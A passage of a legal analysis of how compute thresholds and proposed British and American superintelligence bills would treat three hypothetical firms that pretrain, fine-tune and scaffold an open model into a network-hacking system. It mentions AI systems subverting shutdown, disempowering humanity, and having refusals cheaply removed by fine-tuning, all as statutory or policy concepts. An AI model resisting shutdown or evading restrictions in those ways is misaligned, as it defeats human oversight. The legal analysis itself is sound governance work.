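Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their framework concentrates on training, and they say controls on inference would have to be more invasive. They argue for an early halt partly because, once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments would have to control inference as well as training. They also recognise that reasoning models may be an early sign of a change in how AI improves.

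Some public models are already strong by the treaty's standard. Scher and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss-120b took about 5×10^24 FLOP to train, five times the threshold for the proposed ban. C could download that model instead of B's and add its own scaffold without any further training by anyone.

The treaty's hardware controls are good at detecting large pretraining runs, but they would not reliably catch B or C, who could both use a cluster too small to be covered. Countries would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 4×10^14 useful operations per second each, they would finish B's fine-tuning in 6.5 days and C's inference in about 11, or somewhat longer if inference ran less efficiently. A's pretraining would take about four and a half years on the same chips.

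### Firms A, B and C under each rule

The table compares each firm's compute with the lines that might apply to it. For the FRONTIER Act it uses the July text.

| Regime | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over the 10^23 line; 9% of the 10^25 line | 1.2% of the one-third line | Not counted |
| SB 53 and RAISE | 0.9% of the line | 0.9%, even with A's compute included | Not counted |
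| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 0.9% of the line | 0.01% of the fine-tuning line | Not counted |
| FRONTIER Act | 0.9% of the line | 0.9%, even with A's compute included | Not counted |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 90% of the ban; must report | 3.6% of the post-training ban; 36% of the reporting line | Not counted |

Only A's compute triggers any duties. In the EU, A must meet the basic requirements for general-purpose models, though the Act waives some of these for open-source releases. Under the treaty, A must report its training run. An inspector who examined A's model would find that it lacked the prohibited capability, and nobody would then have a reason under the treaty to look at what B and C did with the model.

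A larger base model would put A, but not C, over the American thresholds. If A had used 1.2×10^26 FLOP, it would be a frontier developer in California, and the treaty would have banned its training run. B's fine-tuning would still fall far short of the EU's one-third threshold, which would then be 4×10^25 FLOP. SB 1047 would have left A responsible for B's version and for C's use of it with new software. It is the only rule in the table that ties anyone's duties to C's scaffolding, and it places those duties on A, the firm that knew least about the scaffolding.

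### The case against thresholds

Ord gives a more extreme example than Firm C's, in which a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference might perform like one trained with 10^27. Ord's rule of thumb gives almost that result, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. A firm could therefore train a model well below the American thresholds and still operate a system that performs like one trained well above them. However, Ord notes that many techniques stop improving results long before a 10,000-fold increase, and that getting past that plateau takes substantial research.

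Legislators could respond by counting inference compute as well, but Ord observes that this would shift the law from regulating dangerous objects to regulating dangerous uses. It would also be hard to decide which inference to count. A popular chatbot may process trillions of tokens a day in millions of unrelated conversations, which don't make it better at hacking. Counting only the compute for a single task avoids this problem, but a court would first have to decide what a task is. C's 100 billion tokens might be one project of 6×10^21 FLOP or a thousand separate attempts of 100 million tokens, each using 6×10^18 FLOP.

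As a compromise, Ord suggests a second, lower threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them make good use of large amounts of inference. A's model would still be just under it. Someone would also have to judge how well a model uses inference, so the rule would lose some of the simplicity that makes compute attractive.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) covers four ways to gain capability with less counted training: inference, fine-tuning, reusing an existing model, and expanding a trained model into a larger one. In the last two, a firm starts with weights that already contain the results of earlier training. This is a loophole only if the law does not count the compute used in that earlier training. Recital 111's cumulative count and SB 53's reference to the original run both suggest that it does count. The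 treaty's limits apply to each run separately, so a firm could follow a pretraining run of 9×10^23 FLOP with several post-training runs of 9×10^22 FLOP and exceed 10^24 FLOP in total. Each of those runs would be large enough to report, which would give inspectors a chance to object.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed figure is a poor way to select dangerous models. For example, Scher and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 3.7×10^24 in three years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the required compute by a factor of about 7.

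As training becomes more efficient, a fixed compute threshold allows stronger models beneath it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would make this worse, because it lets the regulator raise the threshold but never lower it. The same clause requires the regulator to consider advances in efficiency, which are usually a reason to lower the threshold. The drafters may have worried that 10^26 would soon capture routine models, but a model doesn't become safe because more firms can afford to train it.

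### What thresholds do well

Compute has practical advantages over capability tests. A firm can calculate how much compute a training run will use before starting it, and a regulator can look for a large pretraining run from outside the firm because the run needs thousands of expensive chips. A capability test requires access to a working model, so it can't be done until the model exists.

Supporters also claim less for thresholds than critics sometimes suggest. Heim and Koessler (2024), cited by both Ord and Scher and colleagues, see training compute as an initial filter for picking out models to examine more closely. A filter can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. If it picks out a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing, and the regulator can then leave the firm alone.

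Supporters of training-compute definitions have another good argument, which is that improvements requiring little compute depend on pretraining that requires a lot. If fine-tuning and scaffolding produce dangerous results only on strong base models, a regulator who supervises every strong base model also supervises the starting point of every dangerous system.

For this to work, the line must leave room for later improvements. Suppose legislators are worried about systems equivalent to one trained with 10^26 FLOP. They expect fine-tuning to be worth a factor of 5 in training compute and extra inference a factor of 25. If the two effects multiply, the line should be:

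10^26 ÷ (5 × 25) = 8×10^23 FLOP

A's model would be just above that line, as would gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek's V3-Base and many ordinary models whose users do nothing dangerous with them. Covering so many models might be reasonable if the line is used to trigger reporting. The line is only approximate, because the factors of 5 and 25 are rough.

### From a reporting line to a crime

The errors that a filter can tolerate are much more serious in a criminal law. If 100 training runs cross a threshold and 5 of them produce dangerous systems, a reporting duty gives the other 95 developers some avoidable paperwork. A law that makes crossing the threshold a crime turns those 95 into criminals, although their models threatened no one. A domestic law that copied the treaty's ban would criminalise the gpt-oss-120b run, even though OpenAI's worst-case test in 2025 did not find a High level of capability.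 It would also criminalise a run that wasted 2×10^24 FLOP on corrupted data and produced nothing useful. But a court would have to acquit A, B and C, because none of them crossed the threshold.

Criminal law uses numerical proxies. A driver over the speed limit is guilty even on an empty road, and drink-driving laws set a fixed alcohol level although alcohol affects people differently. These offences are acceptable largely because people can easily know the limit and stay within it, and because the penalty for a simple breach is usually modest. A ban on unlicensed training above a threshold could be justified in a similar way, because the wrong would be avoiding inspection, whether or not the model proves dangerous. A sentence of up to 20 years, as in the American bill on superintelligence, would be much harder to justify by compute alone.

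The evidence is also less certain near the limit than the formulas suggest. Suppose A rented 1,000 H100s for 26.3 days. Each chip can perform 9.9×10^14 operations per second at its peak, and the investigator has to estimate how much of that speed the training achieved. The total is 9×10^23 FLOP if the training achieved 40%, but just over 10^24 if it achieved 45%, which would put A over the treaty's limit. Regulators can settle such a difference by asking for better records, but in a criminal trial it may be enough for reasonable doubt.

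It is also unclear whether training compute includes the operations used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. Counting them raises the total by a third under the formulas given earlier, or by more if the software discards many of the attempts. A penal statute would have to specify whether those operations count.

Compute makes one part of the prosecution's case easier, because firms plan large runs in advance, and emails and purchase orders can show that managers knew roughly how much compute they would use. SB 53's definition covers a person who has started training and intends to reach the threshold, so a similar criminal law could apply before the run was complete. But managers can know the size of a run without knowing that the resulting model will be dangerous. The treaty presumes that unauthorised development that breaks its limits is aimed at creating superintelligence.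 Governments may find that presumption useful in dealing with one another, but a judge in an American criminal trial could not require jurors to presume a defendant's purpose in this way. The Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that such an instruction is unconstitutional, because the prosecution must prove every element of the crime.

Changing a compute threshold can leave developers without fair warning. MIRI's summary of the treaty says a single official could make emergency changes to its thresholds for up to 30 days before the council of member states had to approve them. If a country's criminal law followed those changes automatically, a training run that was legal when it started could become a crime before it finished. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives at least 180 days' notice of any increase and applies it only to later obligations. Under the Artificial Intelligence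 Risk Evaluation Act, a new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress, which gives developers more warning but makes it harder for the law to keep up with the technology.

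## Two bills that define the offence by capability

A low FLOP count would not protect Firms A, B and C under the British and American bills of September 2026, because both bills define the forbidden system by what it can do. Their main target is superintelligence, meaning AI too capable for people to control, but both also cover lesser abilities that could lead to superintelligence, including hacking. Those provisions matter more for the three firms, since a system that can take over a computer network may be far from superintelligent.

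The British bill started as a draft by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, with supporting the work. Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets backbenchers argue briefly for proposed legislation (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). An MP needs only a title to introduce a bill this way and can publish the text later.

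Like the draft, the title of Sobel's bill covers the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems. The definition Pinsent Masons quotes from the bill differs from the draft's only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". This should make no difference, because the Interpretation Act 1978 normally makes singular words in a statute include the plural. Sobel may still change other parts of the draft before MPs debate them.

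### What the British draft forbids

Section 3 of ControlAI's draft defines an artificial superintelligence (ASI) system as an AI system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom. It must be able to do so because of its capabilities to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police in their work.

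These verbs differ considerably in strength. Neutralising the police suggests defeating them, whereas any successful fraudster circumvents them. The requirement of serious damage to national security excludes a fraudster's software, but the draft doesn't specify how much damage is serious or whether a system must be able to overcome all four authorities. The definition doesn't require general intelligence, so a system that was good only at hacking could qualify.

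An "AI system" is one that can adapt its behaviour to inputs or to its environment in ways its developers did not fully specify. The definition does not refer to weights or training. A model running inside a scaffold fits it at least as well as a bare model does, so a court could treat everything Firm C assembled as one system. The American bill also uses the word "system", so the same argument could be made under it.

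Section 5 adds four "precursor skills", abilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence: attacking computer systems, manipulating people into causing serious harm, acquiring financial resources, and developing high-risk technology such as biological weapons. The Home Secretary would have to specify all four in regulations and could add more. Until those regulations existed, no ability would legally count as a precursor skill.

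The cybersecurity skill is the capability to independently gain unauthorised access to information systems, networks or digital infrastructure. This is broader than the capability in the example, because the network need not be well defended and the AI system need not take it over.

A system has a skill independently if it can use the skill without meaningful human control over the important steps. A person's involvement does not count as control if it is nominal, or if the person only provides resources or access, or carries out actions "at the direction of the system". C's payment for tokens would therefore not count, and choosing a target and pressing start probably would not either.

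The words about carrying out actions could also count against B. Suppose someone types each command that B's model suggests into a computer and pastes back the result. That person is doing a scaffold's job by hand, at the model's direction, so B's model might have the skill independently, without C's software.

### Developing and facilitating

Under section 7, a person commits an offence by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop an ASI system or to facilitate its development. This includes activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. On the most natural reading, deliberately training a model to be materially better at breaking into networks would be an offence, even if no ASI system ever existed and the defendant did not want one.

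This approach avoids much of the argument about which firm created the capability, because the court looks at what the defendant was trying to improve. It also makes the offence very broad. The draft defines "material" only for section 13, where an improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the system's capacity for the skill. A court would probably apply the same definition to section 7.

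The improvement can start from a low level. Xiaomi's training raised a small model's score at reproducing software vulnerabilities from 5.7 to 47.0. An expert might well call that a meaningful increase in hacking ability, although the model was still far from being able to take over a defended network.

Under section 7(3), it is no defence to the intentional offence that the work was meant to be beneficial, followed a voluntary safety code, or was an adjunct to other research. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, which included training on intrusion exercises, would have been hard to defend in Britain under this law.

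The draft does not exempt safety testing by developers, though it lets government inspectors operate and test a system. Its main offences also bind the Crown, and it isn't clear that the inspectors' powers would cover the AI Security Institute if it built a better hacking scaffold for its own research.

A person can also commit the section 7 offence through reckless disregard of the risk. In *R v G* (2003), a case about criminal damage, the House of Lords held that a reckless defendant must have been aware of the risk. ControlAI's draft does not require that awareness. The prosecution would have to prove that there was a substantial risk and that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have acted differently.

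Section 8(2) makes the first of these much easier to prove by presuming a substantial risk if the defendant's activities resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill, or were "materially connected with" one. A neighbouring provision, on defendants who ignored the required precautions, applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". Section 8(2) has no such words, so a prosecutor could argue that the defendant cannot contest the presumption. A British court would probably resist that reading, because the Human Rights Act requires courts to interpret statutes consistently with the presumption of innocence where possible.

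Regulations under section 13 would set the precautions. These would include filtering training data, ensuring that training does not reward precursor skills, and managing general abilities that might transfer to those skills. Breaching them without a reasonable excuse is a separate offence punishable by a fine. The provision that sets the fine refers to the wrong subsection, which Parliament would have to correct.

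Section 14 creates another serious offence: intentionally working towards AI systems that carry out much of AI research themselves, and that set or influence its direction without a person approving each important stage in advance. This research includes designing and testing "components" of AI systems. C could commit this offence by setting its agents to improve their own scaffold overnight, even if the scaffold had nothing to do with hacking.

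### Deploying and operating

Section 9 covers anyone who intentionally deploys or operates an ASI system. Recklessness is not enough, and improving a precursor skill does not meet the requirement for a finished system.

It is unclear what the defendant has to intend. C intends to run its software, but it may not know that the software has become an ASI system. English courts normally presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind about each important fact, so C would probably have to know, or at least believe, that its software had the capabilities of an ASI system.

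Staff of a firm that recklessly develops such a system can face life imprisonment, but a firm that recklessly operates it commits no offence under section 9, even though the danger appears at that stage. C's legal position therefore depends heavily on whether building a scaffold counts as development, a word the draft does not define.

Under section 10, a person commits the offence again on each day they continue the activity. This partly solves the problem of a person who learns late what a system can do. If C learns this on Monday and keeps running its system, running it on Tuesday can be a crime even though running it on Monday was not.

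### Individuals, borders and penalties

Section 22 greatly extends the liability of individuals. The court must treat an individual as having committed another person's offence if they are partly responsible for it or take part in activities that contribute to it. The ordinary law on accessories requires an intention to assist or encourage, but section 22 mentions intention only in the defence.

To use that defence, an individual has to show three things:

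- that they did not intend to take part in activities that would or might contribute to an offence;
- that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so;
- that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

The word "might" makes the defence very hard for anyone who helps to publish open weights, because everyone in the field knows that someone might train a published model for hacking. An engineer at Firm A would face this difficulty even though they could honestly say that nobody expected B's training or C's scaffold.

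The defence also puts the burden of proof on the accused, who could face a life sentence. In 2004 the House of Lords dealt with a similar problem in *Attorney General's Reference (No 4 of 2002)*, which concerned a terrorism offence. The court read the defence in that case as requiring the defendant only to raise some evidence for it, after which the prosecution had to disprove it. A court might read section 22 the same way.

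Section 22 applies only to individuals, but a prosecutor might use it indirectly against a company. If the court treats one of A's senior managers as having committed B's offence, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 could make A guilty as well. It is debatable whether section 250 covers an offence that the manager is only treated as having committed.

The draft applies only to activities carried out in the United Kingdom. Under section 38, that includes any activity if a substantial part of its technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place there. If C's staff work in Manchester and rent computers in Iceland, C is probably covered. A foreign firm is also covered if it directs, controls, materially influences or causes activities in the United Kingdom.

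Suppose instead that A trained its model in California and published it there, and C downloaded B's version in Manchester. A prosecutor could claim that A materially influenced C's work. But the draft's factors for judging influence include funding decisions, allocation of staff and power to end a project. These suggest a parent company running a British laboratory, not a publisher that has never heard of C.

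For the main offences, an individual faces up to life in prison. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. If the offence continues, the court can add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For example, a company with an annual turnover of £365 million could be fined up to £36.5 million, plus up to £50,000 a day if the offence continues.

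The judge must consider each offender's role and level of control when sentencing. The judge can therefore weigh A's distant contribution against C's direct one, but only after they have been found guilty.

After a conviction, the court must also order the forfeiture, and normally the destruction, of relevant weights, software and hardware, including copies and derivatives. The draft does not limit this to the offender's own property, so if a jury convicted only C, the order could in principle extend to A's original weights. Nobody could enforce it against the thousands of copies on other people's computers.

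### The three firms under the British draft

The following results assume that all three firms work in Britain, the regulations are in force, and the firms otherwise act as in the example.

| Provision | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 7, intent | Not guilty if it sought only general ability | Guilty if it trained the model to hack | Guilty if it built the scaffold for hacking |
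| Section 7, recklessness | Open | Open, but a stronger case than against A | Open, if scaffolding is development |
| Section 9, operating | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty only if this is an ASI system and C knew |
| Section 13, precautions | Depends on the regulations | Depends on the regulations | Possibly outside them |
| Section 22, staff | Open | Open, if C commits an offence | Open, if C or another firm commits an offence |

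A's biggest risk is liability for recklessness. Its model lacked the prohibited capability, but publishing the weights was arguably connected with B and C's later improvements. If a court accepts that connection, the presumption of risk applies to A because of what other firms did months later. A would then have to rely on having acted reasonably, for example by testing before release how far an attacker could extend the model's capabilities.

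The court must consider how foreseeable the risk was and any warnings or test results that A ignored. It must also consider extra precautions, except those designed to manage the dangers of an ASI system rather than prevent its development. Filtering hacking material from the training data would clearly help A. Training the model to refuse requests might help less, because a prosecutor could argue that this training only managed an ability A had already built.

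B is the easiest firm to convict if it set out to improve the model's hacking ability, even if it knew nothing about C. If B was training a general programming assistant and the hacking ability was a by-product, a charge of the intentional offence would probably fail, and the prosecution would again have to prove recklessness.

C has changed no weights, but its scaffold may still have been designed to improve a precursor skill. That skill is "a capability of an AI system", and the scaffold is part of the system. A firm that only raised the token limit on someone else's scaffold could more plausibly argue that it was operating the system rather than developing it. The precautions for training would fit C badly, since most concern data and optimisation processes that C never used.

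Whether C's system is an ASI system is a question of fact. Taking over a police force's network could make that force ineffective for a time, but criminal gangs have disabled public bodies' computers with software that nobody called superintelligent. A court would have to decide how much damage the system could do and how long the damage would last, with little guidance from the draft.

### The American bill

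Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported its unveiling on 23 September. The bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules were in place.

Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence in two ways in a summary they issued before introducing the bill. The first definition covers a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. The second covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

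The words about easy modification make a firm responsible for what its model could readily become. They suit a model that has a dangerous ability but refuses to use it, since removing refusals is often cheap, better than a model to which someone has to add the ability, because the summary gives no measure of ease. At the chip speed and price used earlier, B's fine-tuning would take about 2,500 chip-hours and cost about $5,000, compared with about $1.25 million for A's pretraining. A prosecutor would call that easy, but A would answer that B also needed training tasks and specialists who knew how to use them, and that these cost more than the chips.

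The ease of modifying a model also changes with time. A modification that only a few laboratories can make this year may be routine next year, after someone publishes a better method or a useful set of examples. A firm that only kept its old model could then possess a banned system.

According to the summary, the easy-modification test applies only to abilities across a broad range of tasks. DeepSeek's results showed that cheap fine-tuning improves narrow skills much more than general ability. A is therefore less likely to fall under this test than it first appears, because B and C made its model better at one dangerous task rather than at most of what people do.

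The bill's ban on precursors is more likely to reach the three firms. Reason reports that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and another is circumventing restrictions to hack into computers. A third is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office three weeks before the unveiling, mentions that ability.

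No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. Deployment includes internal use, so a company cannot avoid the ban by keeping a system away from customers. Criminal penalties apply to both reckless and intentional violations. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and companies face the "corporate death penalty", a common name for forcing a company to dissolve or lose its right to operate.

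### The three firms under the American bill

The next table considers only the hacking trait and sets aside what each firm knew.

| Verb | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop | Open: its model lacked the full capability | Open: its version was unreliable without a scaffold | Yes, if assembling the system is development |
| Possess | It has only the base model | It has only its own version | Yes, at least while the system runs |
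| Fund | No | No | Yes, since it pays for the system |
| Deploy | It released only the base model | It released only its own version | Yes, even if it has no customers |

Several answers depend on how often a system must succeed to count as having the trait. In the earlier invented test, A's base model took over the network in 2% of trials, B's version in 20%, and B's version inside C's scaffold in 70%. All three firms developed a banned system if a single success is enough, but only C did if the system must succeed in more than half of trials.

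The words "could lead to" may give the prosecution another argument. They describe a characteristic that might produce superintelligence, not a model that might later acquire the characteristic. But if the six listed traits are only examples, a prosecutor could argue that strong programming ability is itself a characteristic that could lead to superintelligence. A's base model might then be illegal from the start, along with many ordinary programming assistants.

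Automating research creates a similar risk for A. A general-purpose model that writes and runs training code may have the capacity to automate part of AI research, although nobody in the example was worried about that. If so, the hacking dispute would hardly matter, because A alone would have developed a banned trait and passed it to B and C.

The American bill is broader than the British draft because it makes possessing a dangerous system an offence in itself. Anyone who downloaded B's version would possess it, including a student who never ran it. A conviction would still require proof of the necessary state of mind, so someone who read about C's results and kept the file would be easier to convict than someone who had forgotten it was there.

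Whether C possesses the system between runs depends on whether a court would treat the idle model and scaffold as a system. That question doesn't arise for deployment, because C ran the system.

The ban on funding could apply to people outside the three firms. An investor who paid for C's computing, knowing what C was building, would be an obvious defendant. A cloud company that gave B free computing credits under a general programme for small firms would be much harder to convict. However, a reckless failure to look into B's plans might be enough if the company already had warnings.

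### Vagueness and models already in use

Critics of both bills can argue that the definitions are too vague. In American law, a criminal statute is void if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court used this rule to strike down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes posing a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

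That distinction helps with the parts of the bills that concern a real system with an ability experts can test. It helps less with a charge based on a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, because nobody can reliably measure how one ability will lead to another. Reason also objects that the American bill uses "recursive self-improvement" (AI that repeatedly builds better AI) without defining it.

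Supporters reply that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition for the bill, attributes this argument to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It is a good argument for giving a regulator power to intervene early, but a weaker one for imprisonment, because developers need to know before starting work which side of the boundary their project is on. Detailed regulations or an advance ruling from the regulator would meet part of the objection.

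Reason's other main objection is that the American bill would outlaw systems already in use. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said current models could hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, two of the traits it bans. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. It is debatable whether that greatly accelerates research, but the bill also covers systems that automate it.

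The sponsors openly intend to reach today's technology. In the September announcement from Sanders's office, Casar said Congress should immediately ban systems too powerful to control. The announcement lists recent cases in which AI agents hacked into other companies' systems, and notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover one breach. Under the sponsors' plan, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from existing systems. That could work for a model on a company's own servers, but not for copies of A's model that strangers had already downloaded.

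The British draft would be more lenient toward existing models. A company could keep running a model that already had a precursor skill, unless the model was an ASI system, but could not deliberately improve that skill. The Home Secretary could still order the company to stop running the model for up to six months at a time if the skill posed a material risk to national security, even if the company had broken no law.

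### The governments' response

The British government has declined to support the bill, and Stan reports that it does not consider a ban the right approach. Figueiredo writes that ministers were leaving room for narrower measures on risks to national security. A minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, gave one reason for caution the previous year, when she told the House of Lords that existing rules already applied to AI (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She also said the government took the possibility of superintelligence seriously. But rules about using AI do not necessarily stop a firm from building a dangerous system that it has not yet used.

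In a letter of 11 September described by Stan, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change course, back the bill and seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Sobel had argued before introducing the bill that superintelligence threatened national security and that delaying international talks would make it harder to control. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, makes a similar case for outright prevention, citing warnings of extinction from leading scientists and the heads of AI companies.

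These arguments support a ban on superintelligence more directly than they support the draft's wider offences. In the Commons, Sobel spoke of an entity that could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. C's hacking system need not do any of those things, but the people who built it could receive the same maximum sentence.

The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was due on Friday 13 November. The Commons normally considers private members' bills on Fridays. A bill low on the day's list usually gets no debate, and a single MP can then block it by objecting. Sobel's bill is not known to have progressed since that date.

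Pressure for some kind of law has continued. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reported in October that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would ask the government to restrict the development of superintelligent AI. On 30 November, Andy Burnham told MPs that the day should start a new conversation about AI (transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne, 2026). He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Section 14 of ControlAI's draft would make much of that work a crime.

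The American bill also has poor prospects. Pinsent Masons considered it unlikely to advance against the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Reason reports that Casar now favours a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the new Congress, which might attract some Republican support. A law that narrow could leave B and C free to add hacking ability, as long as their systems did not help to build better AI.

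## When the original trainer is liable

Firm A never had a system with the prohibited capability. Unless a special provision such as section 22 of the British draft applied, prosecutors would have to show that A committed the offence itself, used an unwitting person to commit it, helped another firm commit it, or gave help that it believed someone would use for such a crime.

### A as the principal offender

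An offence of making something may not require a harmful result. Building a bomb, for example, is generally a crime whether or not it explodes. If the AI offence works the same way, and a court treats the capability as a circumstance, the court only has to examine A's model as it was when A finished work on it. The model lacked the capability then, so A is not guilty, and causation doesn't need to be argued. Under the same approach, A would be guilty if it had deliberately trained the model to hack and the statute forbade that work, as section 7 of the British draft does.

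Causation matters if the court treats the capability as a result, or if the statute punishes anyone who "causes" a prohibited system to exist. A's main defence would then be *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the heroin case mentioned earlier. Kennedy had only supplied the heroin, so prosecutors could not show that he had "administered" it, as one statutory offence required. They also could not prove the related offences of causing someone to take it, because the victim had made his own choice.

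In *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026), the Court of Appeal explained that the law treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves. One person's advice or help therefore does not cause another's voluntary act in the way that a stove causes a kettle to boil. A later act breaks the chain of causation if it is free, deliberate and informed. The House of Lords has held that supplying a drug never makes someone guilty of manslaughter when a fully informed and responsible adult takes it and dies.

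The rule also covers later acts by people other than the victim. In *R v Latif* (1996), a smuggler handed over heroin in Pakistan, and British customs officers, who knew what it was, brought it into Britain. The House of Lords held that the smuggler was not guilty of the completed offence because the officers had acted freely. He was still guilty of an attempt because he had meant the drugs to reach Britain, whereas A had no comparable intention.

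Fine-tuning by a stranger usually fits this rule. B's engineers were adults under no pressure, they chose the training tasks, and nobody at A asked them to fine-tune the model. It is harder to say whether they were informed. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data accidentally weakened a model's safety training. A firm that removed refusals that way would not have made an informed choice to produce a dangerous system, so its act might not break the chain of causation. Prosecutors would still have to prove A's state of mind, and A may have been as unaware as B.

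The Field case helps to define "informed". Benjamin Field was convicted of murdering Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher who died after taking whisky and a sedative. In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction because Farquhar did not know that the man giving him whisky wanted him dead. A different panel of the court disagreed and quashed the conviction in April 2026. In December the Supreme Court unanimously agreed that it could not stand, according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case*. The Supreme Court held that a supplier's secret wish for someone to die does not, by itself, make that person's decision to drink uninformed. Field faces a retrial.

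The Court of Appeal distinguished a secret intention from a secret fact. If Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, Farquhar's decision to drink whisky would not have been fully informed, because the drug made drinking much more dangerous. By analogy, A's private hope that someone would turn its model into a weapon would not make B's choice uninformed. But if A had found a dangerous ability in testing and told users that the model lacked it, B and C would have been mistaken about what the model could do. A could not then rely so easily on their choices to avoid liability.

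Legislatures can also replace the rule in *Kennedy*. In *Environment Agency v Empress Car Co* (1998), a company kept diesel near a river in a tank with an unlocked tap, and an unknown person opened it. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution because the vandalism was an ordinary risk. American federal law imposes a minimum sentence of 20 years on a dealer in certain drugs if a buyer dies from using them, even though the buyer chose to take them. If an AI statute followed either approach, A could be responsible for foreseeable fine-tuning even though B acted freely.

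### Using an innocent agent

The law treats a person who gets an unwitting person to carry out a crime as the principal. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave a nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse decided not to use it, but the nurse's young son found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder. American federal law has a similar rule for anyone who willfully causes another person to do a criminal act.

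This doctrine matters because C may not know what its system can do. If C lacks the required state of mind, it commits no crime, and A cannot be an accessory. But A could be guilty as principal if it had planned for C to unknowingly assemble the prohibited system on A's behalf, for example by publishing a model with a concealed hacking ability and an apparently harmless scaffold that activated it.

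In the example, A had no such plan and had never heard of C. Innocent agency requires the principal to have the guilty mind that the person doing the act lacks, so it does not cover someone who merely supplies a thing that a stranger later misuses or misunderstands.

### Helping another firm commit the offence

The victims in *Kennedy* and *Field* committed no crime by taking drugs or alcohol, so nobody could be their accessory, but B or C may well commit a crime. The academic writers discussed in the *Field* judgment argue that courts should deal with a helper through the rules on accessories, not by treating the other person's act as the helper's own. The accessory rules focus on what A knew and intended.

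In the US Supreme Court case *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), Justus Rosemond had joined two others to sell a pound of marijuana. One of the buyers punched one of the sellers and ran off with the drugs, and either Rosemond or a companion fired at the buyers. Prosecutors argued that even if Rosemond had not fired, he had aided the crime of using a gun during a drug deal.

The Court held that an aider's act can be small and can help with just one part of the crime, so A's publication of the weights would probably qualify. But the aider must intend the whole crime. A person who takes an active part in a criminal plan normally has that intention if they learned what the plan involved early enough to walk away. If Rosemond learned of the gun only when someone fired it, he had not chosen to help with an armed deal.

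A knew nothing about B's plans when it published its weights, and learning about them a year later would not turn the publication into aiding. A's position would be much worse if the three firms had agreed to divide the work so that none built the whole system. The US Supreme Court noted that confederates cannot escape liability by each taking a different element of the crime.

In a footnote to *Rosemond*, reproduced by FindLaw, the Court declined to decide whether a gun-shop owner aids a crime by selling a weapon to a criminal, "knowing but not caring" how it will be used. A firm that sold model access to a known hacking group would be in a similar position. A firm that published weights for everyone would have a stronger defence, because it would not know which users were criminals.

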